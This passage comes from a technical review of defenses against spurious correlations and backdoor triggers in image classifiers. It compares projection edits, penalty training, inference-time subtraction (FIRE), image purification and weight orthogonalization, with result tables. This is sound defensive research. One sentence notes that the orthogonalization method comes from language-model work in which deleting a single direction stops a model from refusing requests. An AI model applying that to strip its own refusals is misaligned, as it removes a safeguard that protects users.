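| Both | 97.6% / 97.0% | 98.8% / 27.3% | 99.4% / 6.1% |

No version of the edit repaired VGG16 or EfficientNet-B0. ResNet-18 reached 97% on both measures, but the projection made it classify every test image as class 0. Combined with a box detector, the projection amounts to a rule that any bird next to a green box belongs to class 0. This rule scored well because all the test images with the box belonged to class 0. The experiment included no class 1 birds next to a green box, and the network would probably misclassify them.

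The VGG16 results also show a weakness of attribution maps as evidence. When the edit depended on the predicted class, the box's share of the attribution fell from 22.7% to 11.3%, but accuracy did not change.

For skin lesions, the researchers made an additional test set by adding a reflection to every image. Here the first number is accuracy on clean images and the second is accuracy with the added reflection:

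| Images edited | ResNet-18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% / 50.1% | 79.5% / 20.1% | 85.3% / 57.9% |
| All | 61.0% / 45.1% | 63.8% / 56.8% | 51.5% / 51.7% |
| Network predicts an associated class | 83.3% / 59.5% | 78.2% / 47.7% | 78.6% / 65.7% |
| Classifier detects the confounder | 83.0% / 46.2% | 79.2% / 27.6% | 83.5% / 59.8% |
| Both | 83.0% / 50.3% | 79.2% / 27.4% | 84.4% / 63.0% |

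Using the predicted class as the condition raised accuracy on images with reflections by 8 to 28 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 7 points. The detector did worse, and for ResNet-18 it reduced accuracy on images with reflections.

### When the condition is wrong

If the rule misses a confounded image, the network still uses the confounder. Editing every image with a reflection raised VGG16's accuracy by 37 points, but editing only when the detector responded raised it by less than 8. Bareeva and colleagues attribute such gaps to conditions that failed to trigger. A rule based on the predicted class also misses images in which the confounder leads to an unexpected class. The researchers linked reflections with benign keratosis, for example, so the rule may miss an image that the network mistakes for another lesion because of a reflection.

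A false alarm applies the edit to a clean image and causes the damage that the rule should prevent. This happened to class 1 birds in ResNet-18. The network correctly classified them as class 1, which triggered the edit, and the edit changed the prediction to class 0.

Even when an image is correctly chosen for editing, the edit can damage its useful features. On unaltered photographs that contained a plaster, marker or reflection, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy fell from 83.9% to about 60% under every version of the edit. Some of this loss is to be expected, because the artifacts usually indicated the right class in these photographs, but a network that had learned to recognise the lesions well should have lost less.

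An owner who can reliably detect a backdoor's trigger could refuse to classify images that contain it, and would not need the projection.

### Five methods of correction

Delzer and Bender did not test reactive correction, which appeared too recently for their study. They compared these methods, all starting from the same biased networks:

- P-ClArC is the projection edit. Delzer and Bender also trained the layers after it for up to 25 passes through the data, so their results reflect both steps together.
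- RR-ClArC, from *From Hope to Safety*, trains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the confounder. It changes the weights and adds no layer.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to change each picture just enough to change the network's answer. A teacher, normally a human expert, checks whether the true class has changed too. If it has not, the picture joins the training data with its original label, which shows the network that the altered feature does not determine the class.
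- Group DRO, which concentrates training on the groups with the highest loss, needs a group label for every image, and strong limits on the size of the weights so that the network does not merely memorise the small groups.
- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a set with equally many images from each group. It assumes that the earlier layers already compute the useful features and that the last layer gives them too little weight.

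The loss for RR-ClArC is

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\big(v^\top \nabla_a [m^\top f(a)]\big)^2$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $f(a)$ the class scores computed from activation $a$, and $\nabla_a$ the gradient with respect to the activation. The term in brackets is the rate at which a weighted sum of the scores changes as the activation moves along $v$. The weights $m$ can exempt a class, so a network could in principle keep using stripes for zebras but not for horses. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

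*From Hope to Safety* reports that RR-ClArC, which trains with the penalty, gave the best balance between accuracy on clean and on biased data. The paper also states that some loss of clean accuracy is to be expected, because training suppresses useful concepts that overlap with the confounder.

### A test with very little data

Delzer and Bender deliberately made the task hard. They used ResNet-18 networks without any previous training, and two-class problems with one confounder each:

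| Dataset | What defines the class | Confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Whether the person is smiling | Opacity of a watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Whether the person has blond hair | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Cancer in a tissue sample | Colour cast of the hospital's images |
| Follicles | Cell layers around an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

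Each of the first four datasets came in two versions. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class lacked the confounder and 98% of the other had it. In the asymmetric version, half of one class had the confounder, but only 2% of the other did. Each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images, held back from training to help choose settings. A minority group therefore had 8 training images and 2 validation images. Follicles is a real dataset of 1,507 images with a milder natural imbalance, and the researchers left it as it was.

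The test sets were much larger. The main measure was average group accuracy, the unweighted average of the accuracies on the four combinations of class and confounder. Before correction, the network for symmetric Squares scored 51.1% on this measure and 1.8% on its worst group, because it had learned to classify images almost entirely by the background instead of the square.

### When projection alone is enough

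That network also shows why a projection sometimes needs further training. Projection alone was enough in the earlier logistic regression example because the confounder occurred only in class A and the model had already learned to separate clean A points from clean B points. The asymmetric datasets resemble this case.

Now suppose, with the same coordinates (confounder, signal), that nearly all A points lie at (0, 1) and nearly all B points at (3, −1), as in the symmetric datasets. A positive sum again means class A, and a model could learn

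$$1.5 - \text{confounder} + 0.2 \times \text{signal}$$

This classifies both majority groups correctly and both minority groups wrongly. Setting the confounder to 0 gives 1.7 for class A and 1.3 for class B, so the model assigns every image to class A. Setting it to 1.5, halfway between the groups, gives 0.2 and −0.2, so the model classifies every image correctly. A different reference point can therefore sometimes help, but only if the model still uses the signal to some extent. If its weight on the signal were zero, all images would get the same score at any reference point, and only training could restore the right boundary.

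Besides a suitable boundary, the edit needs a direction that leaves the useful features intact. In the bird experiment with a backdoor, the unedited networks classified almost all clean birds correctly, so setting the box's component to its clean value should have worked. It probably failed because the box's direction overlapped with features the networks use to classify birds.

### Projection against the other methods

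The next table gives average group accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in per cent, for methods that had the true group labels. CFKD doesn't use these labels. The last row is a plain average of the rows above it.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
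| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
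| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
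| Average | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

Projection improved average group accuracy and worst-group accuracy on every dataset. The gains were largest on Squares, where the confounder is simple. On CelebA Blond, where the confounder is gender, average group accuracy rose by less than two points. Projection had higher average group accuracy than DFR in seven of the nine cases and than Group DRO in six, but its worst-group accuracy was about the same as Group DRO's overall. RR-ClArC and CFKD had higher average group accuracy than projection everywhere except on asymmetric Camelyon17, where neither helped. Delzer and Bender examined the tissue images CFKD generated but could not determine what had gone wrong.

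Projection also took little compute. Estimating the pattern-based vector took seconds, and the training afterwards usually took one or two minutes. RR-ClArC sometimes needed more than 200 passes through the data, and Group DRO more than 1,000. CFKD took the most compute because it requires training an image generator and producing four altered pictures for every image.

The ranking favours CFKD and puts DFR at a disadvantage. CFKD's teacher was a network trained on a balanced version of the data, rather than a person, so CFKD had information that the other methods lacked. Bender is also the lead author of the paper that introduced CFKD. DFR normally uses images that the network has not seen, but here it reused training images, and only 32 of them for every dataset except Follicles. The network usually classified all 32 correctly already, so there was almost no loss left to reduce. On Follicles,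 where DFR had 372 images, it came second.

Group DRO was at a similar disadvantage because it started from a network that had already memorised its minority images. It does much better when it trains a network from scratch on plentiful data, as it did on Waterbirds. The comparison therefore supports projection as a quick repair when labelled minority images are very scarce, but not as a general substitute for retraining. Delzer and Bender also trained only one network for each version of each dataset, so small differences may be due to chance.

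### Group labels found automatically

The researchers repeated the comparison with group labels from SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps. They obtained usable labels in only five of the nine cases, mostly by outlining the clusters by hand. With these labels, P-ClArC still raised average group accuracy in all five, to between 64.6% and 78.3%. But on asymmetric Camelyon17, worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 32.2% even though the average rose.

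RR-ClArC was less reliable. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, its average group accuracy was 57.0% with SpRAy's labels and 68.7% with the true labels. On Follicles it dropped to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network. Wrong labels can spoil both the concept direction and the choice of settings. Delzer and Bender found that the choice of settings explained the result on CelebA Smiling. Another setting they tried would have done about as well as the best one with true labels, but the mislabelled validation images led them to choose a worse one.

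### Choosing settings with two validation images

Applying P-ClArC requires choosing the layer, the type of vector, the class used to estimate the vector, and whether to average the activations over positions. Delzer and Bender had up to 156 combinations to choose from and picked the one with the highest average group accuracy on the validation set.

With two validation images in a minority group, one changed answer moves that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average over four groups by 12.5 points. A poor edit that gets 40% of the minority group right has a 16% chance of getting both images right. Among 20 such edits with independent results, the chance that at least one gets both right is 97%. In practice the results are not independent, because the edits share a network and are tested on the same two images, but a long search still favours lucky results. A good edit that gets 80%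 of the group right has a 36% chance of missing at least one of the two images.

This led to poor choices. On asymmetric CelebA Blond, validation accuracy was highest with the projection at layer 1, while test accuracy was highest at layer 6. On Follicles, the chosen edit used a classifier's weights and reached 76.6% on the test set, while the pattern-based vector with otherwise identical settings would have reached 81.1%. Validation results were more reliable on Squares, probably because two images can represent a group fairly well when only two brightness values matter.

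Knowing the confounder did not remove the need to search for good settings. The best layer for gender in CelebA Blond was layer 4 in the symmetric version and layer 6 in the asymmetric one. Using layer 1 slightly improved the asymmetric network but was the worst choice for the symmetric one, making it less accurate than before. RR-ClArC was even harder to tune, because small changes in its settings could change the results drastically and the best penalty strength varied widely between datasets. Group DRO had only one setting to tune, which left less room for a lucky result and may be why its gains were more consistent.

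## Subtracting a trigger's effect during inference

Someone who discovers a backdoor in a deployed network may lack the training data and be unable to change the weights, but still need an answer for every image. Ahlers and colleagues designed FIRE (Feature-space Inference-time REpair) for this situation. In their example, a car's camera photographs a traffic sign with an attacker's sticker on it. The car can't ignore the sign, so it has to classify it correctly despite the sticker.

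FIRE is a subtraction edit. It estimates the average displacement $b$ that the trigger causes at some layer, and subtracts it from the activation $a$ of an image that seems to contain the trigger:

$$a' = a - \alpha b$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Ahlers and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$, which subtracts the whole displacement.

### Why subtraction needs a detector

Suppose the second number in the earlier two-axis example responds to a trigger instead of a confounder. The average displacement is (0, 4), and clean images average (1, 0.5). Subtraction moves a triggered image from (2, 4) to (2, 0), close to the (2, 0.5) that a projection would give. But subtraction also moves a clean image from (2, 0.5) to (2, −3.5), while a projection leaves it unchanged. FIRE therefore needs a detector to flag suspicious images first, and it edits only those.

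Subtraction preserves differences between images along the trigger's direction. Triggered images at (2, 4) and (2, 5) are still one unit apart after subtraction, whereas projection gives both the same second coordinate. This matters if useful features overlap with the trigger's direction, as they apparently did in the bird classifiers with the green box.

### Tests with known triggers

Ahlers and colleagues first tested whether subtraction works when the displacement is known accurately. They estimated the displacement from 100 pairs of images with and without the trigger. They did this for seven attacks on each of three combinations of network and dataset, 21 configurations in total, all with a 10% poisoning rate. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, which contains German traffic signs in 43 classes.

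The attacks included a fixed patch (BadNets), a blended pattern (Blended), a warp (WaNet), a pattern computed separately for each image (Input-Aware), and three that are new here. FTrojan changes certain spatial frequencies by a fixed amount, which is much like adding the same faint pattern to every image. Bpp reduces the number of colour levels, and Blind tampers with the code that computes the training loss.

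The researchers tried the subtraction at five points in each network: after the first convolution (point 0) and after each of the four blocks of layers that follow (points 1 to 4). The table gives recovered accuracy, in per cent, for a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Clean accuracy | Point 0 | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.8 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 91.3 | 78.6 |
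| Blended | 93.6 | 93.0 | 90.2 | 78.8 | 67.6 | 50.6 |
| FTrojan | 93.6 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 75.6 | 55.1 | 38.9 |
| Blind | 80.2 | 74.3 | 76.0 | 76.5 | 69.0 | 4.3 |
| Bpp | 91.0 | 0.7 | 82.7 | 85.7 | 84.3 | 66.6 |
| WaNet | 91.2 | 13.3 | 7.3 | 89.7 | 87.4 | 60.0 |
| Input-Aware | 91.3 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 22.4 | 88.1 |

Without the edit, recovered accuracy did not exceed 5.3% for any of these attacks. At the best point, the subtraction restored nearly all of the lost accuracy for BadNets (91.7%, compared with 91.8% on clean images) and FTrojan. Results were worst on GTSRB, where recovered accuracy reached only 84.1% for Input-Aware and 85.0% for Bpp, although both networks classified about 97% of clean images correctly.

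The paper states that recovered accuracy came within one percentage point of clean accuracy in over half of the configurations, but its table shows this in only 10 of 21. One of the ten is the Blind attack on GTSRB, where training had largely failed. That network classified only 57% of clean images correctly, and its trigger worked barely half the time.

These results are also a best case, because the researchers chose the best of the five points after seeing how each one performed. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to guess which point to use.

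### Why the best point depends on the attack

For five of the seven attacks, the best point was the same in all three combinations of network and dataset. It was point 0 for Blended and FTrojan, point 2 for Bpp and WaNet, and point 4 for Input-Aware. The exceptions were Blind and BadNets, though for BadNets points 0 to 3 worked almost equally well. So the best point seems to depend mostly on the kind of trigger.

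Some algebra explains why a blended pattern is easiest to remove at the start. The first convolution only multiplies pixels by weights and adds them up, so we can write it as a matrix $W$. A triggered image is $(1-a)x + at$, where $x$ is the original image, $t$ the pattern and $a$ now the blending strength. If $\bar x$ is the average clean image, the average displacement after the convolution is $aW(t - \bar x)$. Subtracting it gives

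$$W\big[(1-a)x + at\big] - aW(t-\bar x) = W\big[(1-a)x + a\bar x\big]$$

The edit removes the pattern $t$ completely. With $a = 0.1$, the rest of the network receives the original picture shifted a tenth of the way towards the average picture, which should hardly affect its output. For a patch, the edit effectively replaces the sticker with the same region of the average picture.

This doesn't work for a warp, because its pixel changes average out to almost nothing across images. Bpp's reduced colour levels probably cause the same problem, since rounding makes some pixels brighter and others darker. Input-Aware is even harder because every image has its own pattern. The network must eventually map these patterns to the same answer, but a common displacement seems to emerge only near the output.

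Subtracting at a later layer, where the trigger's shift is more consistent, can recover less accuracy because later layers discard details of the picture that the class scores don't need. On GTSRB, subtracting the Blended trigger recovered 95.6% accuracy at point 0 and only 25.7% at point 4. Ahlers and colleagues conclude that the best place to subtract is the earliest point where the trigger causes a consistent shift.

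The best layer for detecting a trigger can differ from the best layer for subtracting its effect. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li, 2023) compared triggered images with clean images of the target class and found the largest difference in the second half of the network. There, the features of clean images have begun to resemble the average for their class, but those of triggered images have not. A detector can use that difference even if the network has already lost much of the information needed to recover the true class.

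Ahlers and colleagues also tried replacing the subtraction with a projection around the clean average. In their charts for the smaller network on CIFAR-10, this improved the results for BadNets, FTrojan and Blended but could make them worse for Input-Aware and WaNet. The paper doesn't explain why. Those two attacks require edits deeper in the network, where perhaps the trigger's direction contains more class information, which a projection would erase.

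### FIRE without knowledge of the trigger

In practice, the defender knows neither the trigger nor the best point. FIRE then learns the displacement from the flagged images as they arrive, and tries the points in order:

1. Before any flagged image arrives, FIRE computes the average activation of 100 clean images at each point.
2. When one arrives, FIRE records the network's ordinary answer and makes a corrupted copy of the image by blurring it and altering its colours.
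3. At point 0, it adds the image and its copy to two running averages and uses these to update its estimate of the displacement.
4. It subtracts the estimate from the image's activation and runs the remaining layers.
5. If the answer differs from the ordinary one, FIRE returns the new answer and stops. Otherwise it repeats steps 3 and 4 at the next point. If no point changes the answer, it returns the ordinary one.

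The estimate in step 3 is the weighted average described earlier, with equal weights on the difference of group means and on the effect of corruption. If $\mu_{\text{flagged}}$, $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ and $\mu_{\text{copy}}$ are the average activations of the flagged images, the clean images and the corrupted copies, it simplifies to

$$b = \mu_{\text{flagged}} - \tfrac12\big(\mu_{\text{clean}} + \mu_{\text{copy}}\big)$$

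For the first flagged image, $\mu_{\text{flagged}}$ is that image's own activation, so subtracting $b$ cancels it entirely and leaves the midpoint between the clean average and the image's corrupted copy. At point 0, this amounts to classifying a blurred and faded version of the picture. The subtracted $b$ starts to reflect what the triggered images have in common only as more of them arrive.

The stopping rule in step 5 can cause errors because a changed answer is not necessarily correct. If the model labels a stop sign "speed limit" and a poor estimate at point 0 changes the label to "no entry", FIRE returns "no entry" without trying the later point that would have worked. The estimates at later points also improve more slowly, because FIRE updates their averages only with images whose labels did not change at earlier points.

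### From the first image to the tenth

Ahlers and colleagues measured recovered accuracy for the first and the tenth image in a stream of triggered images. These are the results for the smaller network, in per cent:

| Attack | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | First image | Tenth image | GTSRB: clean accuracy | First image | Tenth image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.9 | 22.6 | 86.2 | 96.1 | 76.5 | 87.0 |
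| Blended | 93.6 | 25.4 | 64.0 | 97.1 | 34.6 | 61.9 |
| FTrojan | 93.6 | 29.4 | 67.7 | 98.1 | 79.2 | 76.4 |
| Blind | 80.2 | 3.8 | 69.8 | 57.3 | 21.9 | 49.0 |
| Bpp | 91.1 | 29.4 | 78.2 | 96.8 | 85.3 | 82.7 |
| WaNet | 91.2 | 17.6 | 71.4 | 96.8 | 20.3 | 42.3 |
| Input-Aware | 91.3 | 24.6 | 72.1 | 97.5 | 71.2 | 61.9 |

On CIFAR-10, average recovered accuracy rose from 22% for the first image to 73% for the tenth, still well below the average clean accuracy of 90%. The larger network, a variant of ResNet-34, gave similar averages.

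The gap was widest for WaNet on GTSRB, where recovered accuracy for the tenth image was 42.3% and clean accuracy was 96.8%. With the known trigger and the best point, subtraction had reached 96.1% on the same network. A good displacement therefore exists, and the low accuracy must come from estimating it from a few unpaired images, from the stopping rule, or from both, but the paper doesn't separate their effects.

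According to the paper, FIRE becomes more effective as evidence accumulates, but recovered accuracy fell between the first and tenth images in three of the GTSRB tests. The percentages are consistent with averages over 1,257 separate streams of ten images. With that many streams, the declines of less than three points for Bpp and FTrojan could be due to chance, but the decline of more than nine points for Input-Aware almost certainly is not.

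How FIRE treats the first image may explain this. Blurring could destroy an Input-Aware pattern without making a traffic sign unrecognisable, so the model would often classify a blurred and faded copy correctly. For later images, FIRE relies more on an average displacement, which barely describes this trigger before point 4.

In a car, the first image may matter more than the tenth, because the driver might pass only one stickered sign. Ten video frames of that sign would be a poor substitute for images of ten different signs, since FIRE would also subtract some of the sign's own features.

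### Cleaning the image instead

The main alternative is to remove the trigger from the picture before the network sees it. Shi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, introduced a method called ZIP, which blurs the image and then restores the missing detail with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise step by step. If $B$ is the blurring operation, $x$ the triggered image and $g$ what the generator produces, the ideal result is roughly

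$$x^* = Bx + (I - B)\,g$$

The coarse structure comes from the original image and the fine detail from the generator. A blurred remnant of the trigger stays in $Bx$, so ZIP works only if that remnant no longer activates the backdoor.

Ahlers and colleagues compared FIRE and ZIP on all 21 configurations. FIRE had higher recovered accuracy in nine of them for the first image and in all 21 for the tenth. After about 0.2 seconds of preparation, FIRE took 12 to 26 milliseconds per image on an A100 graphics processor, while ZIP took 1.4 to 1.5 seconds. FIRE's times do not include the detector.

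ZIP did unusually badly in this comparison, however. It has much higher recovered accuracy in Shi and colleagues' own tests, and also in those of Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *SemPurify*, who mostly followed the same settings. SemPurify is their own method. It also blurs and restores the image, but it guides the restoration with a description of the picture from an image-tagging model. The table gives recovered accuracy, in per cent, for the attacks that the papers have in common:

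| Dataset and attack | ZIP, original tests | ZIP, tests with SemPurify | ZIP, tests with FIRE | SemPurify | FIRE, tenth image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 79.1 | 82.1 | 27.2 | 86.2 | 86.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 58.0 | 58.1 | 45.0 | 82.8 | 64.0 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | – | 55.8 | 33.6 | 82.1 | 71.4 |
| GTSRB, BadNets | 96.0 | 88.3 | 6.3 | 92.8 | 87.0 |
| GTSRB, Blended | 81.3 | 66.6 | 31.3 | 84.6 | 61.9 |
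| GTSRB, WaNet | – | 63.4 | 31.3 | 77.5 | 42.3 |

The papers use different triggers, poisoning rates and networks, so the rows do not rank the methods precisely. A small patch that blurring erases in one experiment may survive it in another. *BDFirewall* (2025) attributes ZIP's failures to treating every kind of trigger the same way. Still, FIRE's win in all 21 configurations is weaker evidence than it appears, because FIRE would have lost to ZIP on all three GTSRB attacks if ZIP had done as well as it did elsewhere.

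No one has compared SemPurify and FIRE directly, but in every row, SemPurify's results from the first image onward matched or exceeded FIRE's results for the tenth image. SemPurify works without a detector or access to the network. It took about half a second per image, though on larger images than FIRE's. It also alters clean images, which lowered average clean accuracy from 89.4% to 86.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.1% to 90.8% on GTSRB. FIRE changes an image only if the detector flags it.

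A much simpler method, ShrinkPad, shrinks the image slightly and pads the border, which takes 3 to 5 milliseconds. Ahlers and colleagues found that it beat FIRE on the first image in 17 of 21 configurations, but on the tenth image in only two, both using the FTrojan attack. They then combined the two methods, using ShrinkPad to make the corrupted copies and dropping the clean average. For the first image, the combined method gives the same result as ShrinkPad alone, because the subtraction replaces the image's activation with that of its copy. For six of the seven attacks, accuracy then improved as more images arrived.

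### Errors by the detector

In the main experiments, every flagged image contained the trigger. A real detector would miss some triggered images, which the network would still assign to the attacker's chosen class. The detector would also flag some clean images.

Jebreel and colleagues' detector compares each image's activations at three layers in the second half of the network with the average for the predicted class, and flags images that are unusually different. Averaged over six attacks, it caught 98.1% of triggered images on CIFAR-10 and flagged 1.3% of clean ones. On GTSRB it caught all triggered images but flagged 5.9% of clean ones. STRIP, a widely used older detector, caught only 44% and 29% of triggered images in the same tests, which would limit recovered accuracy to about those levels however well FIRE worked.

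Even a low false-alarm rate matters if triggers are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images contain the trigger. With the CIFAR-10 rates, Jebreel and colleagues' detector would flag 98 of them along with about 130 clean images, so clean images would make up more than half of those flagged. With the GTSRB rates, they would make up about 85%.

Ahlers and colleagues also tested FIRE with much purer streams, in which 10% or 20% of the images were clean. For the smaller network on CIFAR-10, average recovered accuracy for the tenth image fell from 72.8% to 71.6% with 10% clean images and 68.5% with 20%. This decline makes sense because clean images dilute the estimate. If a fifth of the flagged images are clean, the difference of group means shrinks to about four fifths of the true displacement. In the stream with 20% clean images, accuracy fell most for WaNet, from 71.4% to 59.0%. It rose for Blended,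 from 64.0% to 69.7%, which the paper doesn't explain. Perhaps the full subtraction was too strong for that trigger.

These figures cover only the triggered images in the stream. The paper doesn't report what happened to the clean ones, which the stopping rule puts at particular risk. FIRE stops at the first edit that changes the network's prediction, and any change to a correct prediction on a clean image is an error. This can only affect clean images that the detector flags by mistake, so with Jebreel and colleagues' detector, FIRE could lower clean accuracy by up to 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 5.9 points on GTSRB.

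## Removing a trigger's direction from the weights

Unlike FIRE, a change to the weights needs no detector. But it affects every image the network processes, so it has to disable the trigger without reducing accuracy on clean images.

### Why single neurons are a poor unit

Early attempts to remove backdoors deleted neurons. In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg removed the channels of a late convolutional layer that clean images hardly activated, then trained the network a little further on clean images. Such channels may respond only to the trigger, like the groups of neurons that Gu and colleagues found in their road-sign detectors. The extra training was partly a precaution against attackers who expect pruning, since they can make the backdoor share channels with ordinary features.

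Deleting a neuron is also a projection, because it sets the activation's component along one axis to zero. It works well only if the trigger's direction lies close to a few axes. That is plausible in a convolutional network, where the non-linear function acts on each channel separately. In a vision transformer, the layers add vectors to the residual stream and multiply it by weights, so a feature has no particular reason to line up with one of the stream's 768 numbers. Karayalçin and colleagues therefore consider the search for backdoor neurons less principled in transformers. If a trigger shifted all 768 numbers equally, deleting a tenth of them would leave 95% of the shift's length and damage every other feature that uses those numbers.

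### Orthogonalizing the weights

Karayalçin and colleagues removed a direction instead. They borrowed the method from research on language models, where deleting a single direction can stop a model from refusing requests. Their direction, written $\hat r$ when scaled to length one, is the difference of means over pairs of training images with and without the trigger. They then replaced every weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with

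$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat r\,\hat r^\top W$$

Removing a trigger's direction from the weights is called weight orthogonalization. In a 12-layer model, it changes 25 matrices: the one that turns patches into tokens, and the output matrices of the 12 attention steps and 12 MLPs.

Suppose the stream had only two numbers, with

$$\hat r = \begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{\text{new}}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.8&1.28\\0.6&-0.96\end{pmatrix}$$

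The old matrix maps the input (1, 1) to (3, 3), which has a component of 4.2 along $\hat r$. The new matrix maps it to (0.48, −0.36), whose component along $\hat r$ is 0.6 × 0.48 − 0.8 × 0.36 = 0. This component is zero for every input because $\hat r^\top W_{\text{new}} = 0$.

A token in the stream is a sum of such contributions. If $u_j$ is the input to the $j$-th matrix, the edit turns the sum into

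$$\sum_j (I-\hat r\hat r^\top)\,W_j u_j = (I-\hat r\hat r^\top)\sum_j W_j u_j$$

which is the projection edit with the reference point $z = 0$. P-ClArC would instead set the component to its average on clean images. Gupta and colleagues' single-direction edit does during inference what orthogonalization does in the weights.

The formula doesn't cover the position vectors, the starting vector of [CLS] or the constants that each layer adds. If these stay as they are, the component along $\hat r$ isn't exactly zero, but it is the same for every image, so it carries no information about the trigger. An owner who wanted the component to be closer to its average on clean images could add a suitable multiple of $\hat r$ to those constants.

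### Results for 33 vision transformers

The researchers downloaded backdoored models from the BackdoorBench collection, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and TinyImageNet with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The attacks included SSBA, which uses a neural network to hide a different faint pattern in each image, and TrojanNN, which uses a fixed trigger designed to activate particular neurons. Of the 48 models, 33 had an attack success rate above 90%, and the averages below cover only those.

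As a second test, the researchers steered the models during inference. They subtracted the direction, at its original length, from triggered images at one layer, either from the [CLS] token alone or from all tokens. The table gives averages in per cent:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 12 | 13 | 8 | 33 |
| Attack success rate before any edit | 97.6 | 96.9 | 99.0 | 97.7 |
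| Attack success rate, orthogonalization | 0.3 | 15.9 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Recovered accuracy before any edit | 2.3 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Recovered accuracy, steering [CLS] | 22.8 | 19.7 | 21.6 | 21.3 |
| Recovered accuracy, steering all tokens | 70.6 | 39.5 | 51.9 | 53.8 |
| Recovered accuracy, orthogonalization | 84.6 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 64.7 |
| Clean accuracy before any edit | 95.4 | 78.6 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
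| Clean accuracy, orthogonalization | 93.9 | 78.0 | 70.4 | 82.0 |

Orthogonalization almost eliminated the attack and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the models still misclassified about a third of triggered images. When the direction was instead added to all tokens of clean images, the models assigned 93.7% of those images to the target class, compared with 67.6% when it was added only to [CLS]. This is good evidence that the direction can switch the backdoor on.

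The steering results probably understate how well subtraction can work. The researchers did not tune its strength, and they chose the layer with the largest improvement over the previous layer, which need not be the best layer. For example, if the combined scores for both kinds of steering were 20, 110 and 150 at three successive layers, this rule would choose the second layer even though the third scores higher.

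### Where the trigger enters the [CLS] token

Steering at different layers also shows how trigger information moves through the model. For fixed triggers, such as patches or blended patterns, steering all tokens worked from the earliest layers. At that stage, each token represents its own piece of the trigger, and the all-token vector has separate entries for each piece. For warps and other triggers that vary between images, adding the all-token vector in early layers did not reproduce the full attack. This matches what Ahlers and colleagues found in convolutional networks.

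Steering [CLS] had little effect in early layers, because the trigger's information had not yet reached that token. The effect then rose sharply over two or three layers, earlier for WaNet, SSBA and Bpp than for fixed triggers. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that a model can detect these fainter triggers within each patch separately, whereas detecting a fixed trigger depends on position. For SSBA, the rise came around layers 5 and 6 on all three datasets. Two other transformer designs, DeiT-S and Swin-S, behaved similarly in tests with BadNets and WaNet.

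Cleaning only [CLS] leaves the trigger in the patch tokens, and later attention steps can copy it to [CLS] again. Orthogonalization prevents this because it removes $\hat r$ from all tokens at every layer.

### The blended trigger on CIFAR-100

The one attack that survived orthogonalization was the blended trigger on CIFAR-100, a faint cartoon cat spread over the whole picture. Every other attack on that dataset ended with a success rate below 5%. Since the average over the 13 models was 15.9%, the blended models must have kept an average success rate of at least 52%.

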